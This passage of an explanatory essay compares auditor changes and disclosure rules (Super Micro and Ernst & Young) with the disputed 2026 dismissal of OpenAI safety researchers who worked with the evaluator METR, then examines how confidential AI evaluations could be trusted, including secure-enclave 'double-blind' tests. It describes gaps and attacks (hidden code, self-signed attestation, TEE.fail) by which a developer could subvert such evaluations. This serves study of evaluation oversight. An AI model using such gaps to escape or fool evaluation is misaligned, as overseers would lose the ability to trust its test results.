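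If Tarn were British, its auditor could write to the shareholders before that vote, and Tarn would have to circulate the letter. If the letter arrived too late to circulate, the auditor could have it read aloud at the meeting. An auditor who resigns over something shareholders should know about can require the directors to call a meeting to hear its explanation. An auditor who leaves a listed company must always provide a statement of its reasons. The company then has 14 days to send the statement to its shareholders or ask a court to block it, for instance because the auditor is using it to spread defamatory claims.

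Auditors seem to have made little use of their freedom to speak. A 1999 study by Dunn and colleagues found that very few British auditors mentioned in their resignation letters any problem that shareholders or creditors ought to know about. The present duty to give reasons came later and should have helped. But an auditor can satisfy it with a true but unrevealing reason, such as a routine tender for the audit, and has a strong incentive to do so if it expects the client to sue.

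### Ernst & Young leaves Super Micro

In October 2024, Ernst & Young (EY) gave unusual reasons for leaving its client Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that makes servers for AI data centres. Capital Brief reports that in 2020 Super Micro paid $17.5 million to settle SEC charges of recording revenue too early, without admitting or denying them. EY had taken over as auditor in March 2023 and was still working on its first annual audit of the company when it left.

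According to TipRanks' *Supermicro plunges after Ernst & Young resigns as registered public accountant*, EY warned the audit committee in late July 2024 about Super Micro's governance, its controls and the completeness of what it was telling EY. In response, the board set up a special committee to investigate. In August, the investment firm Hindenburg Research, which was betting against the stock, accused Super Micro of accounting manipulation. Super Micro then said its annual report would be late because it was reviewing its controls, but didn't disclose EY's warnings.

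EY resigned on Thursday 24 October, and Super Micro announced this on Wednesday 30 October, the last day the rules allowed. Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro* reproduces the passage of EY's letter that the company quoted. In it, EY wrote that it could no longer rely on what the managers and the audit committee told it, and that it was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management". This wording closely follows Item 304, which defines this loss of trust as a reportable event. The Associated Press' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits* reports that EY had also questioned Super Micro's commitment to integrity and whether the board could oversee the chief executive independently. The shares lost a third of their value on the day of the announcement. Longport reports that Hindenburg's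 founder called EY's language among the strongest he had ever seen in an auditor's statement.

The more routine parts of the filing would not have alerted investors to a problem. Super Micro had no bad opinion from EY to disclose because EY had never issued an opinion. It also reported no disagreements or reportable events with EY for the financial years ending in June 2023 and June 2024, according to a summary by Moomoo, a trading platform. EY gave its first warning about a month after the second of those years ended.

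Super Micro replied in the same filing that it disagreed with EY's decision to resign and did not expect to have to restate, or correct, accounts it had already published. Bloomberg Tax's *Super Micro Says Auditor Ernst & Young Resigned Amid Review* (2024) points out that the special committee had not finished its review or even obtained all the information it needed. The company's expectation was therefore still weak evidence that its accounts were correct.

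Super Micro hired another large firm, BDO, on 18 November. Fortune (2024) reports that the company had risked removal from the Nasdaq stock exchange because its accounts were late. Two weeks later, the special committee announced that it had found no evidence of misconduct by the managers or the board, and that the facts it had examined did not support EY's conclusions. It still recommended a new finance chief, a chief compliance officer and a general counsel. The committee's only member was a director who had joined the board that August. Outside lawyers and forensic accountants helped her, but the company published only a summary of their work.

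In February 2025, BDO gave a clean opinion on Super Micro's 2024 accounts and an adverse opinion on the company's controls over them. This supports the company on the figures and EY on the controls, and Super Micro reported later in 2025 that its controls still had material weaknesses. The opinions don't settle whether EY was right to distrust the company's managers. BDO needed the same kind of signed assurances from managers that EY had refused to rely on, and evidently accepted them. BDO may have done more checking, learned from the special committee's work, or been less cautious. Both firms' working papers might show which explanation is right, but they are private.

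In July 2026, *Supermicro* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company had suspended employees over an investigation in Taiwan, and that the company said it was cooperating and was not a target. In August, according to IT-Times' *Super Micro im Fokus* (2026), a report found that top managers had not known about "diversion", which usually means sending goods to buyers who are not allowed to have them. The shares rose 31% that month, and *Super Micro Computer (NASDAQ: SMCI) Stock Surges 31%* (Prior, 2026) gave the outcome of an internal investigation as one of the causes. These events concern where servers went, so they can't show whether EY was right to distrust the managers in 2024. Internal investigations have now cleared the managers twice without investors seeing the evidence.

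### How much the filings disclose

About 16 American public companies change auditor every week, according to Ideagen's *Auditor changes*, which works out to more than 800 a year. In 2005, more than 1,400 did, and they gave no reason for nearly three-quarters of the changes, according to a report by the research firm Glass Lewis described in Accounting Today's *Glass Lewis Makes Case for Upping Auditor-Swap Disclosures*. Glass Lewis wanted the SEC to require specific reasons. A committee advising the US Treasury also called for fuller disclosure of auditor changes in 2008, the Journal of Accountancy reports, but companies still don't have to give their reasons.

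*Auditor-Client Disagreements, Auditor Resignations, And Audit Fees Charged By Successor Auditors* (Lei, Zhou and Wang, 2020) found 1,761 disclosed disagreements between 2003 and 2016, about 126 a year. Compared with the 1,400 auditor changes in 2005, that would be roughly one in eleven, though the number of changes varies from year to year. The study matched each disagreement with a change of auditor at a similar company that had disclosed none. Auditors were more likely to have resigned when there was a disagreement, especially if they were one of the four largest accounting firms. The new auditors also charged more to companies that had disclosed disagreements, apparently because they saw the disclosure as a sign of risk.

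These figures cannot show how often auditors and managers disagree. Lei and colleagues note that a company has to disclose a disagreement on Form 8-K only if the auditor leaves. If Tarn and its auditor disagree about the bicycles every winter but the auditor stays, Tarn does not have to tell its shareholders. Super Micro's investors waited three months to learn about EY's warnings for the same reason.

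Investors react to some auditor departures. The most useful clue may be whether the company names a new auditor in the same filing. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* (2018) describes a 2008 study by Lynch that measured how far share prices moved on the announcement day beyond what the wider market would explain.

| What the company announced | Average effect on the share price |
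|---|---|
| The departure and the new auditor together | No significant effect |
| Only the departure: the auditor was dismissed | −1.06% |
| Only the departure: the auditor declined to stand again | −2.04% |
| Only the departure: the auditor resigned | −2.86% |

A company with no replacement ready probably did not expect the change or has had trouble finding a firm to take the job. Super Micro was in the bottom row, and its fall was more than ten times the average for that row. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* also found that companies in that row were the most likely to show statistical signs of manipulated accounts and to be at risk of bankruptcy.

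The label "resigned" is less reliable by itself. A company that expects its auditor to resign may dismiss it first, and a company must still report a resignation when its auditor leaves on friendly terms after months of notice.

A company's stated reason for changing auditors matters to investors. *Market Response to Earnings Surprises Conditional on Reasons for an Auditor Change* examined 802 changes between 1991 and 1997. When a company switched because of a disagreement or the fee, its share price afterwards responded less to unexpectedly good or bad profits, which suggests that investors trusted the profit figures less. When it switched to get better service, the response grew stronger. Companies that changed for good reasons therefore had something to gain by explaining themselves, so it is rather odd that many gave no reason.

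### Do companies find friendlier auditors?

*Qualified Audit Opinions and Auditor Switching* (Chow and Rice, 1982) compared American companies' audit opinions before and after a change of auditor. Companies were more likely to switch after a qualified opinion, but those that switched were no more likely to get a clean opinion the next year than those that kept their auditor. Switching auditors to get a better opinion, known as opinion shopping, seemed to be common but ineffective.

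In *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000), Clive Lennox argued that comparing companies that switch auditors after a bad opinion with those that stay is the wrong way to test whether switching helps. If 60 out of 100 companies in each group get another bad opinion, switching appears to achieve nothing. But the companies that switched may have been in worse shape. If their old auditors would have given 75 of them another bad opinion, switching reduced the number of bad opinions by 15.

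Nobody can observe the opinion that the old auditor would have given, so Lennox estimated it from the companies' finances and earlier opinions. The estimates suggest that British companies would have received bad opinions more often if they had made the opposite choice about switching. Some shopped successfully by keeping their auditor, because a new one would have been stricter. The result depends on how well the statistical model predicts opinions that no auditor wrote, but its logic seems right to me. An outsider therefore can't rule out opinion shopping just because a company's opinions didn't improve.

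Research on the accounts themselves is just as mixed. Several studies look at how much of a company's profit depends on its managers' estimates instead of cash received, because managers can adjust those estimates to flatter the accounts. Davidson and colleagues (2006) found that such adjustments did not increase on average after a change of auditor. That average could include a minority of companies that changed auditors in order to make these adjustments, and others whose new auditors stopped them.

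### Reading an ordinary filing

A calculation with invented figures shows why some parts of a filing are more useful than others. Suppose auditors leave 1,000 companies, 100 of which have a serious accounting problem.

Nearly every company reports no disagreements with its auditor, including 890 of the 900 sound companies and 80 of the 100 troubled ones. Of the 970 companies that make this statement, about 8% (80) are troubled. An investor would have guessed 10% before reading it, so the statement is barely reassuring.

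Now suppose the auditor resigned with no replacement ready at 45 of the sound companies and 30 of the troubled ones. An investor who sees this combination should put the chance of a serious problem at 30 in 75, or 40%. A statement that the auditor no longer trusts the managers would raise that chance much further, since a sound company would rarely have to publish one. But most troubled companies don't have to publish one either, so the filings are much better at confirming a suspicion than at removing one.

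Standard wording also weakens the reassuring parts of the disclosure. Lawyers copy the phrases of Item 304 from one filing to the next, and a 2011 study by Calderon and colleagues found that companies treat the rule as a checklist and give little insight into why they changed auditors. The former auditor's letter is less independent than it looks. According to Thomson Reuters, companies typically get the auditor's approval of a draft before they publish the filing. This makes it difficult to lie, because the auditor could refuse to agree, but it also gives both sides a reason to settle on the shortest text that neither can call false.

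If the partner in charge of Tarn's audit had grumbled about the bicycles but never threatened to qualify the opinion, Tarn could truthfully report that there was no disagreement, and the auditor could truthfully agree. Shareholders would know that Tarn had dismissed the auditor, but not whether the reason was its fees or its strictness.

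## How can outsiders judge a disputed dismissal in AI evaluation?

When Tarn changes its auditor, shareholders get a dated notice, and the auditor can dispute it in public. OpenAI had no duty to give such a notice when it dismissed three safety researchers around the end of September 2026, and outsiders learned of the dismissals from *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI accuses the three of mishandling sensitive information. They reply that dealing with outside safety groups was their job.

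Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni were employees of OpenAI, not auditors or evaluators, so the nearest parallel in finance is a company that dismisses its own finance staff after they have dealt with the auditor.

Nobody has publicly reported a case in which a frontier developer ended an evaluator's contract or access because of a dispute. This is only mildly reassuring, because a developer can decline to renew a contract, and if the terms are confidential, the evaluator may not be free to say why the work stopped.

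### What each side has said

Korbak had studied why the written reasoning of OpenAI's newest models was becoming harder to monitor, and was METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, also worked on that investigation and was trying to get AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning monitorable. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough, and coined the term "pacing" for deliberately slowing frontier AI.

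Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied wrongdoing and described these roles in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter of 8 October to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies. OpenAI has published much less. Its first confirmation appeared on 1 October in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), and it defended the decision on X on 9 October. Most of the remaining detail comes from Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

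| 2026 | Agreed or undisputed | Asserted by OpenAI | Asserted by the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | Korbak was METR's technical contact, and Balesni also worked on the Hugging Face investigation | Nothing specific | OpenAI was still developing its rules for such work, and Korbak tried to follow them |
| 1 September | The Information, a news site, published an article about OpenAI's Astra model and the difficulty of monitoring it | OpenAI has not disclosed which information the three mishandled | They were not the source and do not know who was |
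| By 1 October | OpenAI dismissed all three | They mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures | OpenAI objected to Korbak's and Balesni's contact with outsiders, and to Wang's access to an executive's email |
| 8–9 October | The three published their letter, and OpenAI replied | An investigation found repeated violations of clear policies; raising safety concerns played no part | They stayed within their jobs, and the dismissals are making former colleagues afraid to speak |
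| 16 November | OpenAI named METR as one of four embedded evaluators | The programme fulfils its commitments under the White House Accord | In October, they had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end METR's work |

OpenAI apparently gave each researcher a different reason, so a reader could believe it about one of the three and doubt it about another. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that he was accused in his exit call of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang's case concerns an executive's email, which she had access to for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, and says that IT failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message, by accident according to the letter, and told the executive within minutes.

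OpenAI's position on METR is unclear. It told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests this work was part of the complaint. But Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the researchers' communication with METR. OpenAI also said it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026). Outsiders can't test this claim without knowing what the breach was.

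The researchers also worded some of their statements carefully. They write that they do not "believe" they exceeded the mandates of their jobs, and that Korbak "made every effort" to follow the policies of the time. Someone who broke a rule without realising it could honestly write the same. Balesni went further on X and denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property, though the letter shows that he shared some materials with outsiders after removing sensitive details. In the letter, the three also mention a rumour inside OpenAI about a shared board-level memo and complain that nobody at the company ever raised it with them.

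METR could probably clear up part of the dispute, since it received Korbak's messages. It declined to comment to NPR.

### Finance staff who talk to the auditor

Suppose Ruth keeps Tarn's stock records. In January, she gives the auditor a list showing that 900 of last year's children's bicycles are still unsold. In February, Tarn fires her for sending confidential supplier prices to her home email address. Two sets of American rules might apply.

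The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and a 2003 SEC rule protect the audit by barring Tarn's officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, from coercing, manipulating, misleading or fraudulently influencing the auditor. The SEC doesn't have to prove that they intended to falsify the accounts, only that they should have known that their action, if it worked, could make the accounts materially misleading. The SEC's examples include threatening to cancel the audit because the auditor objects to the company's accounting, and trying to have a partner removed from the audit for the same reason.

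Firing Ruth could break this rule if the managers did it to stop the auditor from learning about the unsold bicycles. But only the SEC can bring a civil case under the rule, so Ruth can't use it to get her job back. An auditor who finds that Ruth has gone should ask why and perhaps count more bicycles, because the PCAOB's standard on fraud lists a refusal of access to certain employees as a warning sign.

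Another part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects Ruth by barring a listed company from punishing an employee for reporting what she reasonably believes to be fraud against shareholders or a breach of the SEC's rules. The report has to go to a federal agency, Congress, a supervisor, or someone else working for the company with authority to investigate. The outside auditor isn't on that list, so if Ruth told nobody else about the bicycles, she would have to argue that the auditor counts as working for Tarn.

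The outcome of a case can depend on whom the employee told. Two Boeing employees who tested the company's financial controls thought managers were pressing them to approve weak controls, and they spoke to a Seattle newspaper. Boeing fired them. In 2011, the federal appeals court that covers California held that this part of the Act does not protect leaks to the press.

An employee who did report to the right person has a fairly strong position. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in the case of a former UBS analyst that an employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal, but does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. The employer can still win, but only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Ruth could therefore win even if she had sent the supplier prices home, provided Tarn normally overlooked such things.

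### What the law covers at an AI developer

AI evaluation has no close counterpart to the improper-influence rule. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. That might cover lying to an evaluator, but it doesn't cover pressuring an evaluator or the employees who help one.

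The same Act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for disclosing a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Employees are protected only if they tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

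METR isn't on that list, so the Act probably didn't protect Korbak's conversations with METR in themselves, although it might have protected a warning to his manager about the same facts. According to the letter, Balesni discussed his work with directors and senior executives. That could count as a protected disclosure if he told them about a specific and substantial danger, but probably not if he was discussing what the industry should promise about future models.

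An older California law protects employees in any industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. Since 2024, courts have presumed retaliation if an employer punishes such an employee within 90 days of the report, unless the employer rebuts the presumption. The law might not protect an employee who posts on X that a company is making a model harder to monitor, because that practice isn't obviously illegal and the post isn't a report to a manager or a government agency.

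The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would also protect independent contractors, which might help some evaluators. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported on 31 October that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers and had pressed the company about the three dismissals, but their request has no legal force.

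In their letter, the three researchers do not claim that OpenAI broke a whistleblower law. Readers can infer little about OpenAI's motive from this, because a company can lawfully dismiss someone to make colleagues more careful about what they tell an evaluator. A company can also break employment law by accident while dealing with a real leak.

### Weighing facts that fit both stories

Suppose a fictional AI developer, Hollin, ends an outside evaluator's contract two weeks before the evaluator is due to publish its report, and accuses the evaluator of mishandling confidential information. A reader who knows nothing else thinks there is a 25% chance that Hollin meant to suppress the findings and a 75% chance that it had some other reason, such as a real breach or an honest misunderstanding.

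For each new fact, the reader should ask how likely it would be under each explanation. Hollin's accusation does little to distinguish them, because a developer with something to hide would cite confidentiality about as readily as one with a real complaint. Confidentiality is a respectable reason that outsiders can't check. If 80% of developers in each group would cite it, 200 cases of suppression and 600 others remain, so the chance of suppression is still 25%, however firmly Hollin repeats the accusation.

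Now the evaluator publishes a letter disputing Hollin's account. Suppose an evaluator would do this in 70% of the cases of suppression but in only 10% of the others, because an evaluator that had leaked secrets would risk Hollin proving it in front of the evaluator's other clients. That gives 175 letters from the 250 cases of suppression and 75 from the other 750, for a total of 250 letters. Since 175 of those letters come from cases of suppression, the chance of suppression is now 70%.

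In general, if a fact has probability *a* when the developer is suppressing findings and *b* when it isn't, a reader who starts at 25% should move to

0.25*a* / (0.25*a* + 0.75*b*)

Each row of this table starts again from 25%.

| What the reader learns | Probability if Hollin is suppressing findings (*a*) | Probability if it isn't (*b*) | Chance of suppression afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollin cites confidentiality | 0.8 | 0.8 | 25% |
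| The evaluator publishes a dissenting letter | 0.7 | 0.1 | 70% |
| Hollin agrees to a published independent review | 0.1 | 0.5 | About 6% |
| Hollin refuses such a review | 0.9 | 0.5 | About 38% |

A refusal raises the estimated chance that Hollin is suppressing findings, but by less than many people would expect, because half of the developers with nothing to suppress would refuse too. They might be worried about security, or their lawyers might advise against it. Agreement is more informative because a developer that was suppressing findings would seldom risk it. Before Hollin replies, the reader should expect agreement 40% of the time and refusal 60%, and the average of the two resulting estimates, weighted by those probabilities, has to equal the original 25%. So it makes no sense to count a refusal against Hollin if agreement would not have counted in its favour.

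The reader can combine facts by using the result of one calculation as the starting point for the next. A dissenting letter followed by a refusal gives an estimate of about 81%, and a dissenting letter followed by agreement gives about 32%. This works only if the facts are separate pieces of evidence. If three of the evaluator's staff signed the letter and the reader counted it three times, the estimate would rise to 99%, even though the second and third signatures added no new information.

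The conclusion also depends heavily on the reader's initial estimate. The same dissenting letter raises a 10% estimate to about 44%, and a 50% estimate to about 88%. Two people can therefore agree about every piece of evidence and still disagree about Hollin. The arithmetic is useful mainly because they can use it to tell whether they disagree about the evidence or about developers in general.

The letter from OpenAI's former researchers is weaker evidence than the letter in the Hollin example. An evaluator that falsely denies a leak puts its whole business at risk, but people who have just been publicly dismissed have a strong reason to defend themselves whether or not the accusation is true. If they would write such a letter in 90% of cases of suppression and 60% of other cases, the letter would raise a 25% estimate of suppression only to 33%.

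Some details in the letter deserve more weight than the denial as a whole. Wang's account would be risky to invent, because the executive would have any email in which she reported her mistake, and the IT department should have a record of her requests. OpenAI's public replies in the following days did not contradict her on either point, but they didn't go into any details, so this counts only slightly in her favour.

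### Questions to ask about the OpenAI dismissals

The dates are the easiest thing to check. METR published its Hugging Face report on 26 August, about five weeks before the dismissals became public, so OpenAI can't have dismissed anyone to stop that report. It could still have wanted to discourage staff from being so open with METR next time. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting, all three dismissed researchers had posted on X in September to highlight safety concerns or call for slower development, which is consistent with retaliation.

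The timing also fits a response to leaks. The article on Astra appeared on 1 September, and a company that had just suffered a leak would naturally look into who had been talking to outsiders. OpenAI was also pressing evaluators at the time for strict control over what they published. A company getting stricter about secrecy might have punished a real breach that it would have overlooked in June. The most useful date would be the start of OpenAI's investigation, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published it. If the investigation began before the September posts, those posts can't have prompted it.

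How OpenAI treats similar breaches would be stronger evidence than timing. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 after an internal power struggle. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* gives Aschenbrenner's account, which concerns a memo he had shared with outside researchers. His dismissal is consistent with selective enforcement, but a company that enforced its secrecy rules strictly against everyone would also have dismissed him.

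Outsiders can learn even less from other disputed dismissals. OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in early 2026, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that she had opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, OpenAI says she discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Reporters are much more likely to write about a dismissed safety executive than a dismissed accountant, so a list of such cases will look like a pattern even if safety staff are dismissed no more often than anyone else.

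A better comparison would be with an employee who shared equally sensitive information with an outsider for some other purpose, such as an engineer dealing with a chip supplier. If OpenAI only warned the engineer, its treatment of Korbak would look much worse. No such case is public. Another comparison helps OpenAI a little. According to the researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier*, and OpenAI evidently didn't dismiss most of them, so calling for slower development can't have been enough to get someone dismissed. But the three had done more than sign a petition, and two of them worked closely with outsiders.

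Outsiders can infer less from people's silence when those people are not free to speak. The researchers published a four-page letter, but confidentiality duties may still prevent them from describing what they told METR. The problem is an old one at OpenAI, which until 2024 asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, so outsiders could conclude very little from a former employee's silence. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public.

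OpenAI has some fair reasons for its silence. Employers rarely publish the results of a personnel investigation, and a detailed account might repeat the secrets in question. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns, and predicted that it wouldn't because the dismissals were a pretext. If OpenAI doesn't write, that won't show he was right, because a cautious lawyer would advise against writing whether or not the dismissals were a pretext. METR's refusal to comment is no more informative, because it may have promised confidentiality and it wanted to keep working with OpenAI.

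Outsiders would have better evidence if one side gave up some protection. The researchers could agree to let OpenAI publish its findings about them, or OpenAI could release them from confidentiality so they could respond. A side that expected the details to hurt it would be less willing to do this.

Outsiders also don't know who made the decision. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, but that doesn't show who carried out the investigation or approved its conclusions. A research leader whom NPR does not name wrote an internal memo defending the dismissals. It would matter a lot if the people who decided were also responsible for the systems that METR had examined. This is why independent directors at Tarn decide whether to dismiss the auditor, although they don't usually decide whether to dismiss someone like Ruth.

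Balesni says he was coordinating with board members and senior executives, and that they supported what he was doing. Any of them could confirm or deny this without revealing a trade secret. Their confirmation wouldn't prove that he had handled every document properly, but it would make it hard to argue that his contact with outsiders was itself the offence.

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have reviewed the dismissals. Bot Mutiny found no report of an outside review as of 11 October, and none has become public since. The researchers sent a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, among others, with three recommendations. They asked OpenAI to keep its promises to outside evaluators, keep its models monitorable and set out clearly how staff may work with outsiders. They did not ask for an independent review of their own cases, so it would be wrong to treat the lack of one like Hollin's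 refusal and mark OpenAI down for it. If somebody with standing, such as the committee or a member of Congress, publicly asked for a review, OpenAI's answer would be more informative than anything it has published so far. A summary like the one Super Micro released after its internal investigation would be much less useful than a full report.

Finally, outsiders can check what happened to the evaluator. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or to give evaluators much less access. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), OpenAI replied that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors. On 16 November it named METR as one of the four, and in the announcement that Mowshowitz reproduces, it lets METR sample the model at different stages of training. A developer that dismissed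 Korbak to get rid of METR would be unlikely to agree to this.

But by then, lawmakers and reporters were watching, and dropping METR would have looked terrible, so the agreement is weaker evidence in OpenAI's favour than it would have been in August. The agreement is also consistent with OpenAI wanting to keep METR but limit what OpenAI employees told it. Mowshowitz notes that former OpenAI safety researchers find the new programme's terms unacceptable, and the access falls short of what Altman promised in September. OpenAI could have narrowed the access because of the worries about leaks that it gives as its reason for the dismissals, or because it disliked what METR had found in the summer.

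The dismissal may affect how openly OpenAI's staff talk to METR more than it affects METR's formal access. METR has lost a contact who knew the systems and was willing to talk, and whoever replaces Korbak will know how his job ended. Even if OpenAI was entirely right to dismiss him, his replacement might check with a lawyer before answering a question that Korbak would have answered at once. In the summer, METR spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. If METR states in its next report how many it spoke to this time, how long OpenAI took to answer its questions and how often a manager or lawyer sat in, readers will be able to see whether OpenAI's staff have become more guarded.

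## What would let confidential AI evaluations be trusted?

Publishing AI evaluations in full would answer most doubts about them, but it would also reveal test questions, model weights and methods of attack. Several remedies would let developers and evaluators keep these secret while giving outsiders better reason to believe the results. The remedies protect different things, and all of them still require the public to trust someone.

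### A test that neither side can read

To test a developer's model, an evaluator usually has to send the questions to the developer's computers. The developer can then read them and may train a later model on them, deliberately or by accident. If the developer sends the model to the evaluator instead, it risks losing its most valuable asset. Accounting has had a similar leak. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges that it had, among other things, altered past audit files after obtaining stolen lists of the audits that PCAOB inspectors planned to examine.

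*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for an AI developer and an evaluator to keep their secrets from each other. The researchers tried it in the summer of 2026. Google supplied the model, and OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied the privacy software, PySyft. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage runs, evaluated the model using questions from MLCommons, an industry group that maintains AI tests. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own questions.

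The method relies on a secure enclave, a protected environment that special computer chips create. The enclave encrypts its memory with a temporary key, so even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. It also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint. The chip's manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

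Two companies could use an enclave to compare secrets. Suppose Tarn and a rival want to know which of them sold more bicycles, but neither will reveal its sales. They agree on a short program that reads two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes both. Each company checks the enclave's fingerprint to confirm that it is running only this program, then sends in its number.

An AI evaluation is harder because the programs contain secrets too. Google doesn't want to show outsiders all the code that runs its model, and an evaluator may want to hide how it grades the answers. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code if those parts use only operations from an agreed list. The list can include multiplying tables of numbers, but nothing that could send data out of the enclave. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code can't leak the test questions, even though it doesn't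 know what the code does.

The full procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it, the evaluator gathers its questions and grading code, and they agree to work together.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. This side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Both sides ask the enclave for its signed fingerprint and check it.
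4. If their code has to fit together closely, each side uploads a dummy model or test for the other to practise on.
5. Both sides upload the real material, with any secret code blacked out.
6. Each side reads what it can of the other's code, receives confirmation that the hidden parts keep to the agreed list, and approves the run.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side they chose beforehand.

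AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and by then rather old model, on questions that no model had ever processed. The questions covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. According to the newsletter MINT Research, AVERI took no payment, graded the answers itself and gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The pilot was still a clear advance on a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the British government's institute. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the earlier trial used only public material. Anthropic and the institute tested GPT-2, a model from 2019, on five rows of a biology dataset.

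Google's announcement, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, states flatly that Google cannot see the evaluator's questions. The technical report is more cautious, although half of its 30 authors work for Google. It acknowledges three gaps:

- **Hidden code.** Google found it too hard to run Gemini using only open-source components, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or confirm that it kept to the agreed list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
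- **The operating system.** Its source code is public, but outsiders can't rebuild Google's exact version and check that they get the same fingerprint, because each build uses private signing keys.
- **The certificate.** Google's own services signed and verified the enclave's report on itself.

The first gap is the most serious because the agreed list stops hidden code from leaking the questions. The third gap resembles the problem with Wirecard's bank confirmations, which reached the auditor through people with an interest in the answer.

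Enclaves are also less secure than their designers hoped. They are supposed to protect users from a dishonest cloud company unless it conspires with the chip's manufacturer. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, and in this pilot Google owned both the machine and the model. Nothing suggests that Google cheated, and cheating on a minor test would have been an enormous risk. But AVERI had to trust Google more than "double-blind" implies. Using another company's data centre would reduce the problem, if Google were willing to send Gemini's encrypted weights there.

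Trask and colleagues also don't describe any check that the model in the enclave was the one Google's customers use. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype to address this problem, described in *Attestable Audits*, that lets users verify they are talking to a model that passed its tests. Model size is another limit, because the pilot needed only one graphics chip and the largest models need many. Nvidia measured the enclave's computing overhead at under 5%. Most of the effort in the pilot went into legal agreements and reviewing code.

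Even a perfect enclave would protect only the questions and the model. Google couldn't read AVERI's questions, so it couldn't point out a badly worded one or a wrong grade. The public can't either, so readers have to trust AVERI's competence more than they would in an ordinary evaluation. The approach can extend to some other secrets. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research lab, has worked with OpenMined to show how outsiders could query a private training dataset without seeing the sensitive data. But the approach can't help an embedded evaluator who needs to ask an engineer what went wrong.

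### Two versions of one report

An evaluator can write a full report for people with the power to act on it and a shorter one for the public. Accountants already do this when they examine a company's computer security. A SOC 2 report lists the company's controls, the tests and the failures, and usually goes only to customers who agree to keep it confidential. A SOC 3 report gives the public the accountant's opinion without the list of tests.

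The most important feature to copy is that the full and public versions give the same opinion. If the full report on an AI model concludes that its safeguards are inadequate, the public version should include that conclusion, even if the reasons must stay confidential. Under the terms of Transluce's pilot with OpenAI, by contrast, a conclusion about an internal model may go to the board committee without ever being made public.

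Developers and evaluators have separately tried most of the measures that could make confidential evaluations trusted, including METR's statement on whether redactions mattered to its conclusions. But readers have to accept or reject that statement as a whole. An American appeals court dealt with a similar problem in 1973, after a law professor, Robert Vaughn, sued for government records and the agency made a blanket claim that they were exempt. The court required an itemised list giving a reason for each withheld passage. Lawyers call this a Vaughn index. A judge who doubts an entry can read the document in private.

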